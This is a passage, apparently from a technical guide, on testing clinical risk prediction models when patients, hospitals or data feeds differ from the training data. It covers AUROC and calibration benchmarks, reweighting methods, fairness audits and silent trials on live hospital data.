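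The problem also affects comparisons between hospitals. Law, Bosch and colleagues (2024), in *In-Hospital vs 30-Day Sepsis Mortality*, studied 2.55 million older intensive-care patients with sepsis. After adjustment, the odds of dying in hospital were 9% higher at safety-net hospitals, but the odds of dying within 30 days were about the same. Safety-net hospitals sent fewer patients to hospices, so more of the deaths happened in hospital. Of the 174 safety-net hospitals ranked as poor performers on in-hospital deaths, 88 were not poor performers on 30-day deaths.

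An evaluator can avoid much of this by counting deaths within a fixed period, wherever they occur, although that requires data from outside the hospital. Major and Aphinyanaphongs (2020), in *Development, implementation, and prospective validation of a model*, used death or the start of hospice care within 60 days as the outcome. The Toronto researchers counted only deaths in hospital, so the drop they found for nursing-home residents could partly reflect discharge practice.

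### Why ethnicity is difficult to test

Small numbers are the first obstacle. The Stanford data include 8,189 Black patients, but testing on a quarter of them, with a 2% death rate, provides only about 41 deaths. The confidence interval for their AUROC ran from 0.77 to 0.87. A reference model trained on Black patients alone would have to learn from roughly 100 deaths.

Recorded ethnicity is also unreliable. To get large enough groups, Pfohl and colleagues combined Native American patients, Pacific Islander patients, patients who declined to answer and patients whose race was unknown into an "Other" category. In the intensive-care databases, that category also included Asian and Hispanic patients. At Stanford, "Other" had the highest death rate of any group, at 2.9% compared with about 2% for white patients. One possible reason is that staff cannot ask patients who arrive unconscious about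 their race. If so, a missing answer is a sign of severe illness, and a split on this category partly tests how sick patients were on arrival.

If unequal care leaves the same gaps in the training and test data, an out-of-distribution split cannot expose the resulting error, however large the sample. Suppose 100 patients in each of two ethnic groups have heart damage. Doctors order a troponin test for 80 patients in the first group but only 40 in the second, so the records show half as many cases in the second group. A model trained on these records will underestimate the second group's risk. Its low predictions will appear correct because the test data also miss more cases in that group.

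End-of-life care can also distort the outcome. Law and colleagues found that Black patients made up 17% of sepsis patients at safety-net hospitals and 8% at other hospitals. A comparison of in-hospital deaths between ethnic groups could therefore reflect differences in access to hospice care.

### Choosing target hospitals by their patients

In *Beyond the Training Distribution* (June 2026), Ulichney and Coston proposed a way to estimate a model's error at a new hospital when outcomes are missing for patients whom doctors did not test. They trained models at an eICU hospital with typical patients and chose three target hospitals for their demographic make-up. One had younger patients and more African Americans, another had more white patients, and the third had older patients and more patients whose ethnicity was listed as unknown or "other".

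Their method starts from the errors on tested patients at the source hospital and gives each patient a weight:

weight = (how common such patients are at the target ÷ how common they are at the source) ÷ chance of being tested

If patients over 80 make up 10% of the source and 20% of the target, and doctors tested half of those at the source, each tested patient over 80 gets a weight of (0.20 / 0.10) / 0.5 = 4. The method combines these weights with a second model that predicts the size of the error from a patient's characteristics, which reduces the effect of moderate errors in either the weights or the second model.

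In one experiment, the researchers used real patients but simulated their outcomes, so they knew the true error. Their estimates had the least bias at all three target hospitals. But the simulated risk depended only on age, weight and body mass index, so the experiment did not test whether the method can handle differences in risk between ethnic groups. A second experiment used real blood test results, such as raised troponin, but the researchers could not check their estimates because nobody knows what the untested patients' results would have been.

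The method assumes that patients with the same recorded characteristics have the same risk at both hospitals, and that doctors' decisions to test depend only on those characteristics. A doctor who orders a test because a patient looks unwell breaks the second assumption. Breaking either assumption in simulated data made the estimates increasingly biased.

Choosing hospitals by ethnicity or age also does not isolate the effect of either. The source hospital was a large non-teaching hospital in the South. The target hospitals were a large teaching hospital in the South, a large teaching hospital in the Northeast and a mid-sized non-teaching hospital in the Midwest. A difference in error could therefore come from teaching status, region or size as well as from ethnicity or age. To test a demographic change alone, an evaluator would need to compare groups within the same hospital.

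### A fairness audit or a robustness split?

A fairness audit measures how the model that a hospital plans to use performs in each patient group, as in the Toronto results by age and sex. A robustness split is an out-of-distribution split that leaves one of these groups out of the training data.

A hospital that has trained a model on all its patients needs an audit, which tests the model that will affect their care. A split suits a developer who plans to sell a model to hospitals whose patients are missing from the training data. The developer can hold out the available group most similar to those patients and measure how much performance drops.

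Using both together can show what to fix. Suppose a hospital's model has an AUROC of 0.82 for patients under 80, and the hospital tests three models on its patients over 80:

| Trained on | AUROC, patients over 80 |
|---|---|
| All ages | 0.74 |
| Under 80 only | 0.70 |
| Over 80 only | 0.73 |

In the audit, the model scores 0.08 lower for older patients than for younger ones. A model built specially for older patients does no better, so the gap probably arises because their outcomes are harder to predict. In the split, leaving older patients out of training lowers their score by another 0.04. The hospital should keep them in the training data and look for more informative inputs, such as a frailty score.

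An audit should cover calibration as well as ranking. At Stanford, the AUROC for Black patients was close to the overall figure (0.82 against 0.827), but their calibration error was more than twice the overall error. Calibration error does tend to be higher in small groups. AUROC can also be misleadingly high or low in small groups. In *Clinical risk prediction models for worsening heart failure events and all-cause mortality*, a 2026 study of people with kidney disease, AUROC for death ranged from 0.724 for Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients to 0.971 for American Indian or Alaska Native patients. Both groups are small in most American datasets, so chance may explain much of that range.

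### Training for the worst-off group

If an audit finds that a model works badly for one group, the developer can try to train a model that gives that group priority. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all patients. Worst-group training, a form of distributionally robust optimization, instead looks for the model with the smallest value of:

largest average loss in any group

During training, the algorithm keeps increasing the weight of the groups with the highest loss.

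But loss depends on how common death is. In the Stanford data, 4.1% of patients aged 75 to 90 died, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 45. A model that predicted its group's death rate for every patient would have an average log loss of 0.17 for the older group and 0.04 for the younger one. The algorithm would concentrate on older patients even if the model were equally uninformative about both groups. Pfohl and colleagues therefore also tested versions that subtract this baseline or use AUROC to identify the worst group.

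The researchers compared these methods with ordinary training on five tasks, using data from Stanford, MIMIC-III and eICU. They also tried training a separate model for each group, weighting all groups equally, and choosing settings by the worst group's results. With few exceptions, none of these approaches beat ordinary training on all patients. Equal weighting improved calibration for Black patients at Stanford, and separate models improved it for adults under 45. When the researchers applied worst-group training to age groups, predictions for younger patients often got worse without a clear gain in AUROC for older ones.

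Some groups were too small to reveal modest improvements. The researchers also defined groups by only one characteristic at a time, so they could have missed a benefit for older Black women, for example. Special training methods also brought no consistent gain in the later four-database study by Rockenschaub and colleagues. Pfohl and colleagues suggest collecting more data on the groups that a model serves badly, or finding inputs that make their outcomes easier to predict. For nursing-home residents, large datasets already exist. *Development and Temporal External Validation of a Parsimonious, Interpretable Machine Learning Model* (2026) used records of 23,901 people entering long-term care in Taiwan to predict death within six months. A hospital would need to link such records to its own before using them.

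## When a model scores worse on the target patients, is the model at fault?

A lower score doesn't necessarily mean the model is at fault. AUROC depends on how much patients differ in risk, so it can fall in a new group even if every prediction is correct. This is probably why the pneumonia scores had a lower AUROC in nursing-home residents. Researchers have developed several ways to distinguish this effect from a fault in the model, but each rests on assumptions, and most of those assumptions are harder to justify for a split between day and night admissions.

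### How a perfect model can lose AUROC

Suppose a model predicts every patient's risk of death exactly. Half of the source patients have a 1% risk and half have a 20% risk. Half of the target patients have a 10% risk and half have a 20% risk. The table shows what happens to 1,000 patients from each population.

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the lower-risk half | 5 of 500 | 50 of 500 |
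| Deaths in the higher-risk half | 100 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
| Pairs of one death and one survivor | 105 × 895 = 93,975 | 150 × 850 = 127,500 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 100 × 495 = 49,500 | 100 × 450 = 45,000 |
| Pairs ranked wrongly | 5 × 400 = 2,000 | 50 × 400 = 20,000 |
| Tied pairs | 42,475 | 62,500 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.60 |

A tie counts as half a correct pair, so the source AUROC is (49,500 + 21,237.5) / 93,975, or 0.75. The target AUROC is (45,000 + 31,250) / 127,500, or 0.60. The score fell because the target patients are more alike than the source patients. The model is still perfectly calibrated, and no other model with the same inputs could rank the target patients better.

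The earlier label shift example had the opposite result, with AUROC staying at 0.94 while calibration got much worse. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) argues that the two measures respond differently in prognosis and diagnosis. In prognosis, age and illness influence whether a patient later dies. The mix of patients can change without changing the risk for any given kind of patient, so calibration holds but AUROC changes. In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms. If the disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same, AUROC holds but calibration fails.

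Predicting death is prognostic, so an evaluator should expect AUROC to change with case mix and should check calibration closely. Sepsis models are partly diagnostic, because some patients already have sepsis when the model scores them.

### What AUROC should the model have reached?

Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg (2010), in *External validity of risk models*, proposed benchmark values that separate the effect of case mix from the effect of incorrect coefficients (the weights on the model's inputs). Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, described two of these benchmarks.

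The model-based benchmark is the AUROC the model would reach on the target patients if its predicted risks were right. The evaluator repeatedly simulates each patient's outcome from the predicted risk, so a patient with a 20% risk dies in about a fifth of the simulations. The evaluator then calculates the AUROC against these simulated outcomes. Nieboer and colleagues advise at least 100 simulations per patient. In the opening example, this benchmark is 0.60, the same as the observed AUROC, so case mix explains the whole fall.

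To compute the refitted benchmark, the evaluator keeps the model's inputs but re-estimates its coefficients on the target patients. This is a simple form of the target-trained reference. If the benchmark is well above the observed AUROC, new coefficients would improve the model's ranking of patients.

Nieboer and colleagues tested both benchmarks on simulated data with a single input. The table gives median AUROCs for samples of 200 patients.

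| | Source | Target | Model-based benchmark | Refitted benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target patients more alike, coefficient correct | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Target patients more varied, coefficient too strong | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

In the first row, the AUROC fell although the model was right. In the second, the model was wrong, but the AUROC did not change because the more varied patients were easier to rank. A significance test on the change in AUROC flagged the right model in 39% of simulations and the wrong one in only 2%.

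The second row also shows that the model-based benchmark can be too high. No model could have reached 0.96 on those patients. The benchmark is calculated as if the predicted risks were correct, and these were too extreme. The Toronto scores would have the same problem, because the researchers gave deaths extra weight in training. An evaluator would have to recalibrate such scores on source patients before using this benchmark.

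Nieboer and colleagues then examined a model that uses age, movement and pupil reactions to predict death within six months of a brain injury. Its AUROC was 0.71 in the trial used to build it and ranged from 0.64 to 0.85 in 14 other studies. Three of those studies show that similar results can have different interpretations.

| Study | Observed AUROC | Model-based benchmark | Refitted benchmark |
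|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| HIT II | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| APOE | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

The model scored almost the same in SLIN and HIT II, but in SLIN that was about as good as could be expected, because the patients were more alike. Patients in HIT II varied more, so the model should have scored higher there than in the trial it was developed on. Refitting its coefficients would have recovered about half of the shortfall. In APOE, the inputs separated patients far better than the model's predicted risks implied, so those risks were probably not spread widely enough.

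### How different are the two groups?

The benchmarks do not show whether the target patients were different enough to make the test demanding. *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* (Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) addresses this with a membership model, which uses the prediction model's inputs and the outcome to predict whether each patient comes from the source or the target data. If the membership model's AUROC is close to 0.5, the two groups are nearly indistinguishable, and a good result for the prediction model shows only that it works again on similar patients.

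They tried it on a model that estimates the probability of a blood clot in a leg vein. The source patients and the first two target groups came from general practices, and the third target group came from hospital care. The calibration intercept is zero if the average predicted risk is right, negative if that average is too high and positive if it is too low.

| | Patients with a clot | Membership AUROC | Model's AUROC | Calibration intercept |
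|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 22% | – | 0.79 | 0 |
| Target 1 | 16% | 0.56 | 0.76 | −0.52 |
| Target 2 | 13% | 0.71 | 0.82 | −0.05 |
| Target 3 | 23% | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.64 |

Target 1 patients looked most like the source patients, yet the model overestimated their risk. The intercept of −0.52 means their odds should be about 40% lower, so a predicted risk of 20% should be 13%. Something not included in the model probably differed between the two groups. In the hospital group, AUROC rose to 0.85, but AUROC alone would not have shown that the model underestimated risk. A predicted 20% there should have been about 32%.

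A membership model can miss differences in variables it doesn't include, and with many inputs it can overfit and exaggerate the difference between the groups. It also requires patient-level data from both groups, which hospitals often cannot share. Debray and colleagues therefore ask developers to publish the average and spread of their model's predictions on a log-odds scale. AUROC is likely to be higher in the target group if the predictions are more spread out there than in the development group, and lower if they are less spread out.

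### Making the target patients resemble the source

de Jong, Hoogland and colleagues (2023), in *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*, use the membership model to correct the score itself. They give more weight to target patients who look like source patients, and calculate AUROC on the weighted group. For equal-sized groups:

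weight = P(source | patient's record) / P(target | patient's record)

Each pair of patients then counts in proportion to the product of their two weights.

Suppose again that half the source patients have a 1% risk and half have a 20% risk, but only 100 of the 1,000 target patients have a 1% risk. The model's AUROC on the target is 0.56. To match the source mix, each low-risk target patient gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, and each high-risk patient gets 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56. The weighted AUROC is 0.75, the same as in the source, so case mix explains the drop.

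The calculation becomes less reliable as the overlap shrinks. The effective number of patients, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), measures how much information remains.

| Low-risk patients among 1,000 in the target | Weight of each | Effective number of patients |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 360 |
| 10 | 50 | 40 |
| 1 | 500 | 4 |
| 0 | Cannot be calculated | – |

With ten low-risk patients, the weighted AUROC is 0.78 if all ten survive and 0.60 if one dies, because that death is counted as 50 deaths. In the opening example, the target has no patients at 1% risk, so reweighting fails completely, but the model-based benchmark still works.

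In simulations, de Jong and colleagues got unbiased results only if the groups overlapped and the membership model allowed for curved relationships. They also tested eight clot models on 12 sets of patients, and reweighting reduced the variation in AUROC between sets. Debray reported in an earlier presentation of the method, *Propensity-based standardization methods for prediction model research*, that this reduction occurred mostly with the simplest model, which used one blood test. For models with two or more inputs, case mix did not explain the variation.

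The presentation calculates the weights from the outcome as well as the patient's characteristics, so a flexible enough membership model would match the deaths too. The weighted AUROC would then return to its source value however wrong the prediction model was. An evaluator who wants to detect a change in outcome risk should base the weights only on what the record contained at the time of prediction.

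### Heart-valve patients in five Dutch hospitals

In *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (May 2026), Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues weight patients by their characteristics alone. They studied deaths within 30 days of a heart valve replacement done through a catheter instead of open-heart surgery. They used data from the five largest of the 16 hospitals in the Dutch registry, covering 10,693 of its 23,418 patients. They trained a logistic regression on four hospitals at a time and tested it on the fifth.

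The study tests whether the model does as well on outside patients once they are weighted to resemble the source patients, how quickly it gets worse as patients become less similar, and how it does on similar and dissimilar patients separately at the new hospital. The first two results matter to hospitals like those that supplied the training data, and the third matters to a new hospital that wants to use the model.

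To measure similarity, the researchers trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs the records of unusual patients less accurately than those of familiar kinds of patients, so the researchers called a patient dissimilar if the reconstruction error exceeded the 90th percentile among source patients. A hospital can share the trained autoencoder without sharing its records.

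They scored the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, for which lower is better.

| Hospital left out | Death rate | Worse than internal test? | After weighting | Dissimilar patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | Yes | Gap shrank or vanished | Many |
| 2 | 3.2% | No gap reported | – | Few |
| 3 | 3.8% | Yes | Gap shrank or vanished | Few |
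| 4 | 3.9% | Yes | Gap shrank or vanished | Many |
| 5 | 2.7% | Yes | Gap persisted | Many |

At Hospital 4, the model's error rose gradually with patient dissimilarity and jumped only in the least similar tenth of patients. An ordinary external validation would not have shown this pattern and would have suggested that the model transferred poorly. Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that the source hospitals could keep using the model if they withheld predictions for very unusual patients.

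One suggested explanation is that patients at Hospital 5 had a different risk of death than patients with the same records at the other four hospitals. Hospital 5's death rate was 2.7%, compared with 3.4% at the others, and weighting raised it only to 2.8%. This explanation is incomplete, because a lower death rate normally improves the Brier score. Predicting the average risk for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.026 at a 2.7% death rate and 0.033 at 3.4%.

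The table of patient characteristics shows that doctors at Hospital 5 inserted the valve through the leg artery in 56% of patients, compared with 80% to 95% elsewhere. Other hospitals may keep the alternative routes for patients with badly diseased arteries, while Hospital 5 uses them more freely. If so, a record of an alternative route would imply a different risk at Hospital 5. This would be the same kind of error as with the 2 am blood sample, though the study did not test it. The result could also be due to chance, because Hospital 5 had only about 45 deaths.

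Small numbers affect the second question even more, because the researchers divided each hospital's patients into ten groups by similarity, which left four to eight deaths per group on average.

On the third question, dissimilar patients had markedly worse Brier scores at all five hospitals, but the score also gets worse when patients are at higher risk. A perfect prediction has an expected Brier score of 0.029 for a patient with a 3% risk and 0.074 for one with an 8% risk. If dissimilar patients are also sicker, even a perfect model will score worse on them. AUROC differed too, but it also depends on case mix. Comparing predicted with observed deaths in each group would be more informative.

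The weights are also imperfect because they are ratios of similarity scores based on reconstruction error, which does not measure how common a kind of patient is. The researchers acknowledge that weighting does not guarantee a match, so an evaluator should check that the weighted averages agree.

### Dividing a fall among its causes

Weighting shows whether a gap remains after matching. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, go further and split the whole change into three parts. They compare outcomes only for kinds of patients that both groups contain, which they call the shared distribution. If p(x) and q(x) show how common patients with record x are in the source and target, then:

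shared(x) is proportional to p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

To construct it from equal-sized groups, the evaluator weights each source patient by a classifier's estimated probability that the patient came from the target, and each target patient by the estimated probability that they came from the source. No weight can exceed 1, so rare patients cannot dominate as they did above.

Here is an invented day-to-night case in which an error is a wrong alert decision.

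| Kind of patient | Share by day | Share at night | Errors by day | Errors at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No 2 am blood sample | 80% | 40% | 6% | 6% |
| 2 am blood sample | 20% | 40% | 12% | 24% |
| Transfer from a clinic that closes overnight | 0% | 20% | – | 30% |

The formula gives a shared group in which two-thirds of patients have no 2 am sample and one-third do. The error rate is 7.2% for day patients and 18% for night patients. For the shared group it is 8% with daytime outcomes and 12% with night outcomes. The rise therefore splits as follows:

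18 − 7.2 = (8 − 7.2) + (12 − 8) + (18 − 12)

10.8 = 0.8 + 4 + 6

The first part, 0.8 points, arises because the shared group has more of the patients for whom the model already predicted poorly by day. The second part, 4 points, comes from the changed meaning of a 2 am sample. The last part, 6 points, comes from patients who are more common at night, including the transfers that were absent from the training data. Cai and colleagues warn that the boundary between the first and last parts is somewhat arbitrary.

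With real night admissions, the inputs may include the hour of arrival. A classifier can then tell day from night perfectly, so the shared group is empty. The evaluator can leave the hour out of the comparison, but the middle part will then include its effects, along with those of staffing, delays and the unrecorded reason for coming in at night.

The choice of error measure can even reverse the conclusion. Suppose the model predicts a 20% risk for everyone with a 2 am sample. This is right by day, but at night the true risk is 5%. The average Brier score improves from 0.16 to 0.07 because fewer patients die, although a correct prediction would have scored 0.05. The middle part would then be negative, as if the change had helped, even though the model overestimates risk fourfold. Evaluators should therefore check calibration in the shared group before trusting the split.

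*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) divides a fall in performance among more than two causes, such as changes in age, in vital signs given age, and in deaths given everything else. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that shares a total among contributors. Suppose the error rises by 1 point if only the patients change, by 3 if only the outcome risk changes, and by 6 if both do. Changing the patients adds 1 point if it happens first and 6 − 3 = 3 if it happens second, an average of 2. Changing the outcome risk adds 3 points if it happens first and 6 − 1 = 5 if it happens second, an average of 4. The two averages add up to the full 6 points.

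They tested this on models that predicted death in intensive care, trained on four Midwestern hospitals in eICU and tested on 250 patients from four Southern ones. Earlier work had found little loss in performance between regions, so they removed some older patients from the training data to create a loss. The method attributed 29.5% of the rise in the Brier score to age. Adding older Midwestern patients back then cut the rise by 36.6%, and worked better than retraining on the 250 Southern patients or on both groups together. This confirms that the method can find a large change that the researchers made themselves, but nobody knows the correct attribution for the other 70% of the rise.

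The method requires a correct diagram of which variables influence which, and a record of every relevant variable. Zhang and colleagues show why with a simple example in which the same data and the same loss of performance fit two opposite causes. The method also requires that every kind of target patient occur in the source. Night admissions meet none of these requirements. A doctor's worry prompts a blood test, but nobody records the worry. Staffing affects both the timing of tests and the treatment. The overnight transfers have no daytime counterparts. On such data, the method can suggest which causes to investigate but cannot settle how much each contributed.

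An average can also hide a problem confined to a few patients. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a method that searches for subgroups whose predictions have become much worse, and tests whether changed patients or changed outcomes are responsible. One test moved a readmission model between academic and safety-net hospitals and searched for subgroups with at least 5% of patients.

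### What to do about each diagnosis

If the observed AUROC matches both benchmarks and calibration is good, the hospital has nothing to repair, but the model may still be of little use. On the ward from the opening example, it can only separate patients with a 10% risk from those with a 20% risk, and staff might reasonably treat both groups the same way.

If the ranking holds up but the risks are too high or too low, the hospital should recalibrate:

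new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Changing only a corrects the average risk, which is what the first group of clot patients needed. Changing b as well corrects predictions that are too extreme or not extreme enough. Estimating both takes far fewer outcomes than building a model, but as long as b is positive, the order of patients doesn't change, so AUROC stays the same.

Retraining makes sense when the refitted benchmark is clearly higher than the observed score, as in HIT II. How to retrain depends on which patients cause the drop in performance. Cai and colleagues built two models to predict employment from American census data. They trained one on data with too many young people, and reweighting that data raised its accuracy in the general population from 69% to 80%. They trained the other only on people aged 25 or under. That data included no older people to reweight, but new data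 from all ages raised the model's accuracy from 66% to 73%. Elayan and colleagues similarly use membership scores to weight patients when training clinical models.

More elaborate training methods have a poor record, as in the four-database and Stanford comparisons. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) cites another study in which several leading methods failed to improve predictions of death across eICU hospitals. Cai and colleagues found one possible reason in a test on satellite images of a method that trains the model to represent source and target data similarly. The method reduced the loss from changes in the inputs but increased the loss from changes in how outcomes relate to inputs, so the model did no better overall.

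If the middle part of the split is large, the model may lack a variable. Cai and colleagues left education out of an employment model trained in West Virginia. It was 70% accurate there but 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. With education added, a model trained only on West Virginia reached 70% in Maryland. The method did not identify education as the missing variable, so someone had to think of it. For night patients, the reason for arrival would be a good candidate.

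Sometimes a model uses a variable that the new hospital does not record. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested kidney-disease models on MIMIC data in which researchers had to estimate seven inputs. AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.58, about the same as guessing. These scores are little evidence of how hard those patients are to predict, and the remedy is to measure the inputs.

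Withholding predictions suits a small group of patients unlike any in the training data. With the Dutch threshold, about one in ten source patients would also go without a prediction, and at a hospital with many dissimilar patients, the missing predictions could make the model impractical. In the invented night example, withholding predictions for the transfers would reduce the error rate among the remaining patients from 18% to 15%. It would not help patients with a 2 am sample, because their records look just like those of daytime patients.

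## What can a model that passes these tests still get wrong?

A model can pass a split by season, hour or patient group and still fail when a hospital starts using it. Live data are often less complete than the historical records used in the test, and conditions can change in ways nobody thought to test. Staff also act on the predictions, which alters the outcomes the model is meant to predict. Researchers disagree about whether to address these problems with more testing at other hospitals or repeated testing at the hospital that will use the model.

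### What one database cannot show

A split within one hospital's database changes the patients but usually leaves the record system, coding rules and laboratory equipment as they were. More generally, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) explain in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* that an evaluator can make events in a dataset more or less common, but cannot test situations the dataset never contains. Emergency department records, for example, cannot show how a model would perform in intensive care.

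Changes in how a hospital stores its data can reduce a model's performance more than a change of season. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019) tested models on MIMIC-III using the true years of care, which the public version hides. Between 2002 and 2012, AUROC for predicting death in intensive care fell by as much as 0.29. When the researchers grouped the raw record entries into broader categories that they had defined by hand, it fell by at most 0.06. This suggests that much of the original loss came from the form of the records and not from the patients.

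A well-designed seasonal split would not reveal this problem because it balances the calendar years. The remedy may not work elsewhere, because the groupings were specific to MIMIC and another record system would need its own.

This matters less for a hospital that builds a model for its own wards and never shares it, but the evaluator should still retest the model whenever the hospital changes its record software or laboratory equipment.

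### Cleaned records and live data

Historical splits use records that staff have had time to complete and correct, whereas a model in use has only what is in the system at that moment. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of this difference at the University of Michigan. The study's model, trained on 175,934 hospital stays from 2013 to 2017, predicts whether an inpatient will develop a bowel infection caused by *Clostridioides difficile*.

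In a silent trial from July 2020 to June 2021, the researchers ran the model every day on live data without showing the scores to clinical staff. They later extracted cleaned records of the same stays from the hospital's research database.

| Period | Data | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Cleaned | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21 | Cleaned | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21 | Live | 0.767 | 0.189 |

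The first two rows differ only in time, and the last two only in the data feed. The fall in AUROC therefore splits as follows:

total fall = fall over time + fall from using live data

0.011 = −0.005 + 0.016

The model ranked patients slightly better in the second year, but the live feed worsened the ranking by more than that gain. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the total fall runs from −0.033 to 0.056, and the two years had only 157 and 188 infections.

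Time affected the Brier score more than the feed did (0.023 against 0.003). However, fewer than 1% of patients had the infection, so predicting the average risk for everyone would have given a Brier score below 0.01. The model's scores were clearly much too high to use as probabilities, which makes the change in Brier score hard to interpret.

The live and cleaned versions of the data disagreed at least once on 77% of the model's 8,070 inputs. The patient's drug history mattered most. Replacing the live drug history with the cleaned one raised AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787 in the first half of the trial. The live data feed also failed completely on 10 days. Of the 46 stays with very different scores on live and cleaned data, 41 included many days without a working feed.

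Later studies also found lower scores on live data, although they did not separate the effect of the live data feed from the effect of time. In *DEPLOYR*, Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) ran 12 models at Stanford that predict whether a laboratory result will be abnormal. All 12 had an AUROC 0.01 to 0.08 lower on live data. *Artificial intelligence for vascular minimally invasive surgery* cites a silent trial by Kwong and colleagues in which AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than chance. After the researchers fixed the problems, AUROC reached 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent tests.

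Live data can also change which model looks best. Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a machine learning model*, predicted how many patients at a London hospital trust would need an intensive-care bed after planned surgery. One model used routine clinical data, and a fuller one added data from preoperative assessments. The table gives the typical error, in beds per day, for one-day-ahead forecasts at the largest site.

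| Forecast | Cleaned records | Live data |
|---|---|---|
| Routine-data model | 1.10 | 1.28 |
| Fuller model | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Existing booking system | 0.96 | 1.64 |

The two models' ranking reversed in the live test. Assessment and booking fields were 85–95% complete in the cleaned records but only 45–55% complete in the live data, because staff filled in many of them later. The live test covered only 710 operations over three weeks, so chance may have influenced the ranking. At another site, the booking system still beat both models on live data.

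Live performance does not always fall. At a London children's hospital, a model that predicts whether a heart patient's stay will be long or short performed about as well in six months of silent use as it had in testing, according to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*.

An evaluator can reproduce part of this problem in a historical split by deleting every value entered after the time of prediction, if the records show when staff entered each one. This would have exposed the missing assessment fields in London, but it would not simulate a feed that stops working.

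### Searching for the worst case

Evaluators choose splits based on differences they think might matter, and usually test one difference at a time. A model might predict well for patients admitted in winter and for those admitted at weekends but fail on winter weekends, when several things change together. Two methods search for harmful changes automatically.

The method of Subbaswamy and colleagues looks for the group of patients on whom the model does worst. The evaluator chooses what may change, what must stay fixed and how large the group should be. For example, the evaluator might let test ordering change while keeping the share of sick patients the same. The method then finds:

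worst-case loss = highest average loss in any group of the chosen size with the fixed characteristics unchanged

Here is an invented hospital with 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are sick.

| Patients | Number | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, tested | 80 | 10% |
| Sick, not tested | 20 | 50% |
| Healthy, tested | 90 | 40% |
| Healthy, not tested | 810 | 10% |

Overall, the model is wrong for 13.5% of patients. Suppose the evaluator asks for the tenth of patients for whom the model does worst, while keeping the share of sick patients at 10%. The method picks 10 sick patients who were not tested and 90 healthy patients who were, and the model is wrong for 41% of them. This shows that the model's accuracy depends on doctors testing the right people.

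Subbaswamy and colleagues searched for worst-case groups of patients for a sepsis model built from the records of 278,947 emergency visits. They held age, other demographics and sepsis status fixed and let the ordering of a laboratory test vary. The model's hospital ordered the test for 11% of patients, and a second hospital in the same network ordered it for 23%. A worst-case group with a 23% ordering rate contained 39% of the patients. The model was about as accurate in that group as it was at the second hospital.

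The close match is encouraging, but it comes from only one comparison between two hospitals with similar patients. A worst-case estimate should usually be lower than the result at a real hospital, so the match may be partly luck. Accuracy is also a weak measure here, because only 2.1% of patients had sepsis and a model that never predicted it would be 97.9% accurate.

The search needs enough patients of each kind to estimate the model's loss reliably, and the estimates become less certain as the chosen group shrinks. It also needs a sensible group size, which is hard to choose. In the invented example, the worst tenth represents a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones, which no real hospital would do.

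Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, make this criticism and propose limiting the change itself. The evaluator specifies how a habit such as test ordering might shift, and by how much at most:

new log-odds of a test = old log-odds + δ

In their simulated hospital, doctors test 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. If δ can be anything from −2 to +2, testing can vary within these limits:

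| δ | Healthy patients tested | Sick patients tested |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 5% | 27% |
| 0 | 27% | 73% |
| +2 | 73% | 95% |

Sick patients remain more likely to have a test throughout, so the changes are believable. The method then estimates the model's loss for any δ from the source data:

loss after the change ≈ current loss + slope × δ + ½ × curvature × δ²

With several habits, each has its own δ, and the method searches for the most harmful combination. The approximation works best for small changes. In the simulated hospital, it correctly identified a drop in testing as the worst case, while a small increase slightly improved the predictions.

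In a larger test, the researchers used computer-generated faces and allowed 31 features of the population to shift at once. Using the search, they found combinations that reduced a classifier's accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. When they allowed shifts four times as large, the average drop was 23 percentage points. They did not test the method on hospital records.

Both methods can find combinations of changes that an evaluator would miss, but they can't find a change in something the hospital does not record, such as why a patient came in at 2 am. Thams and colleagues warn that a good worst-case result can give false confidence if the evaluator left out an important change.

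### When the second hospital is too similar

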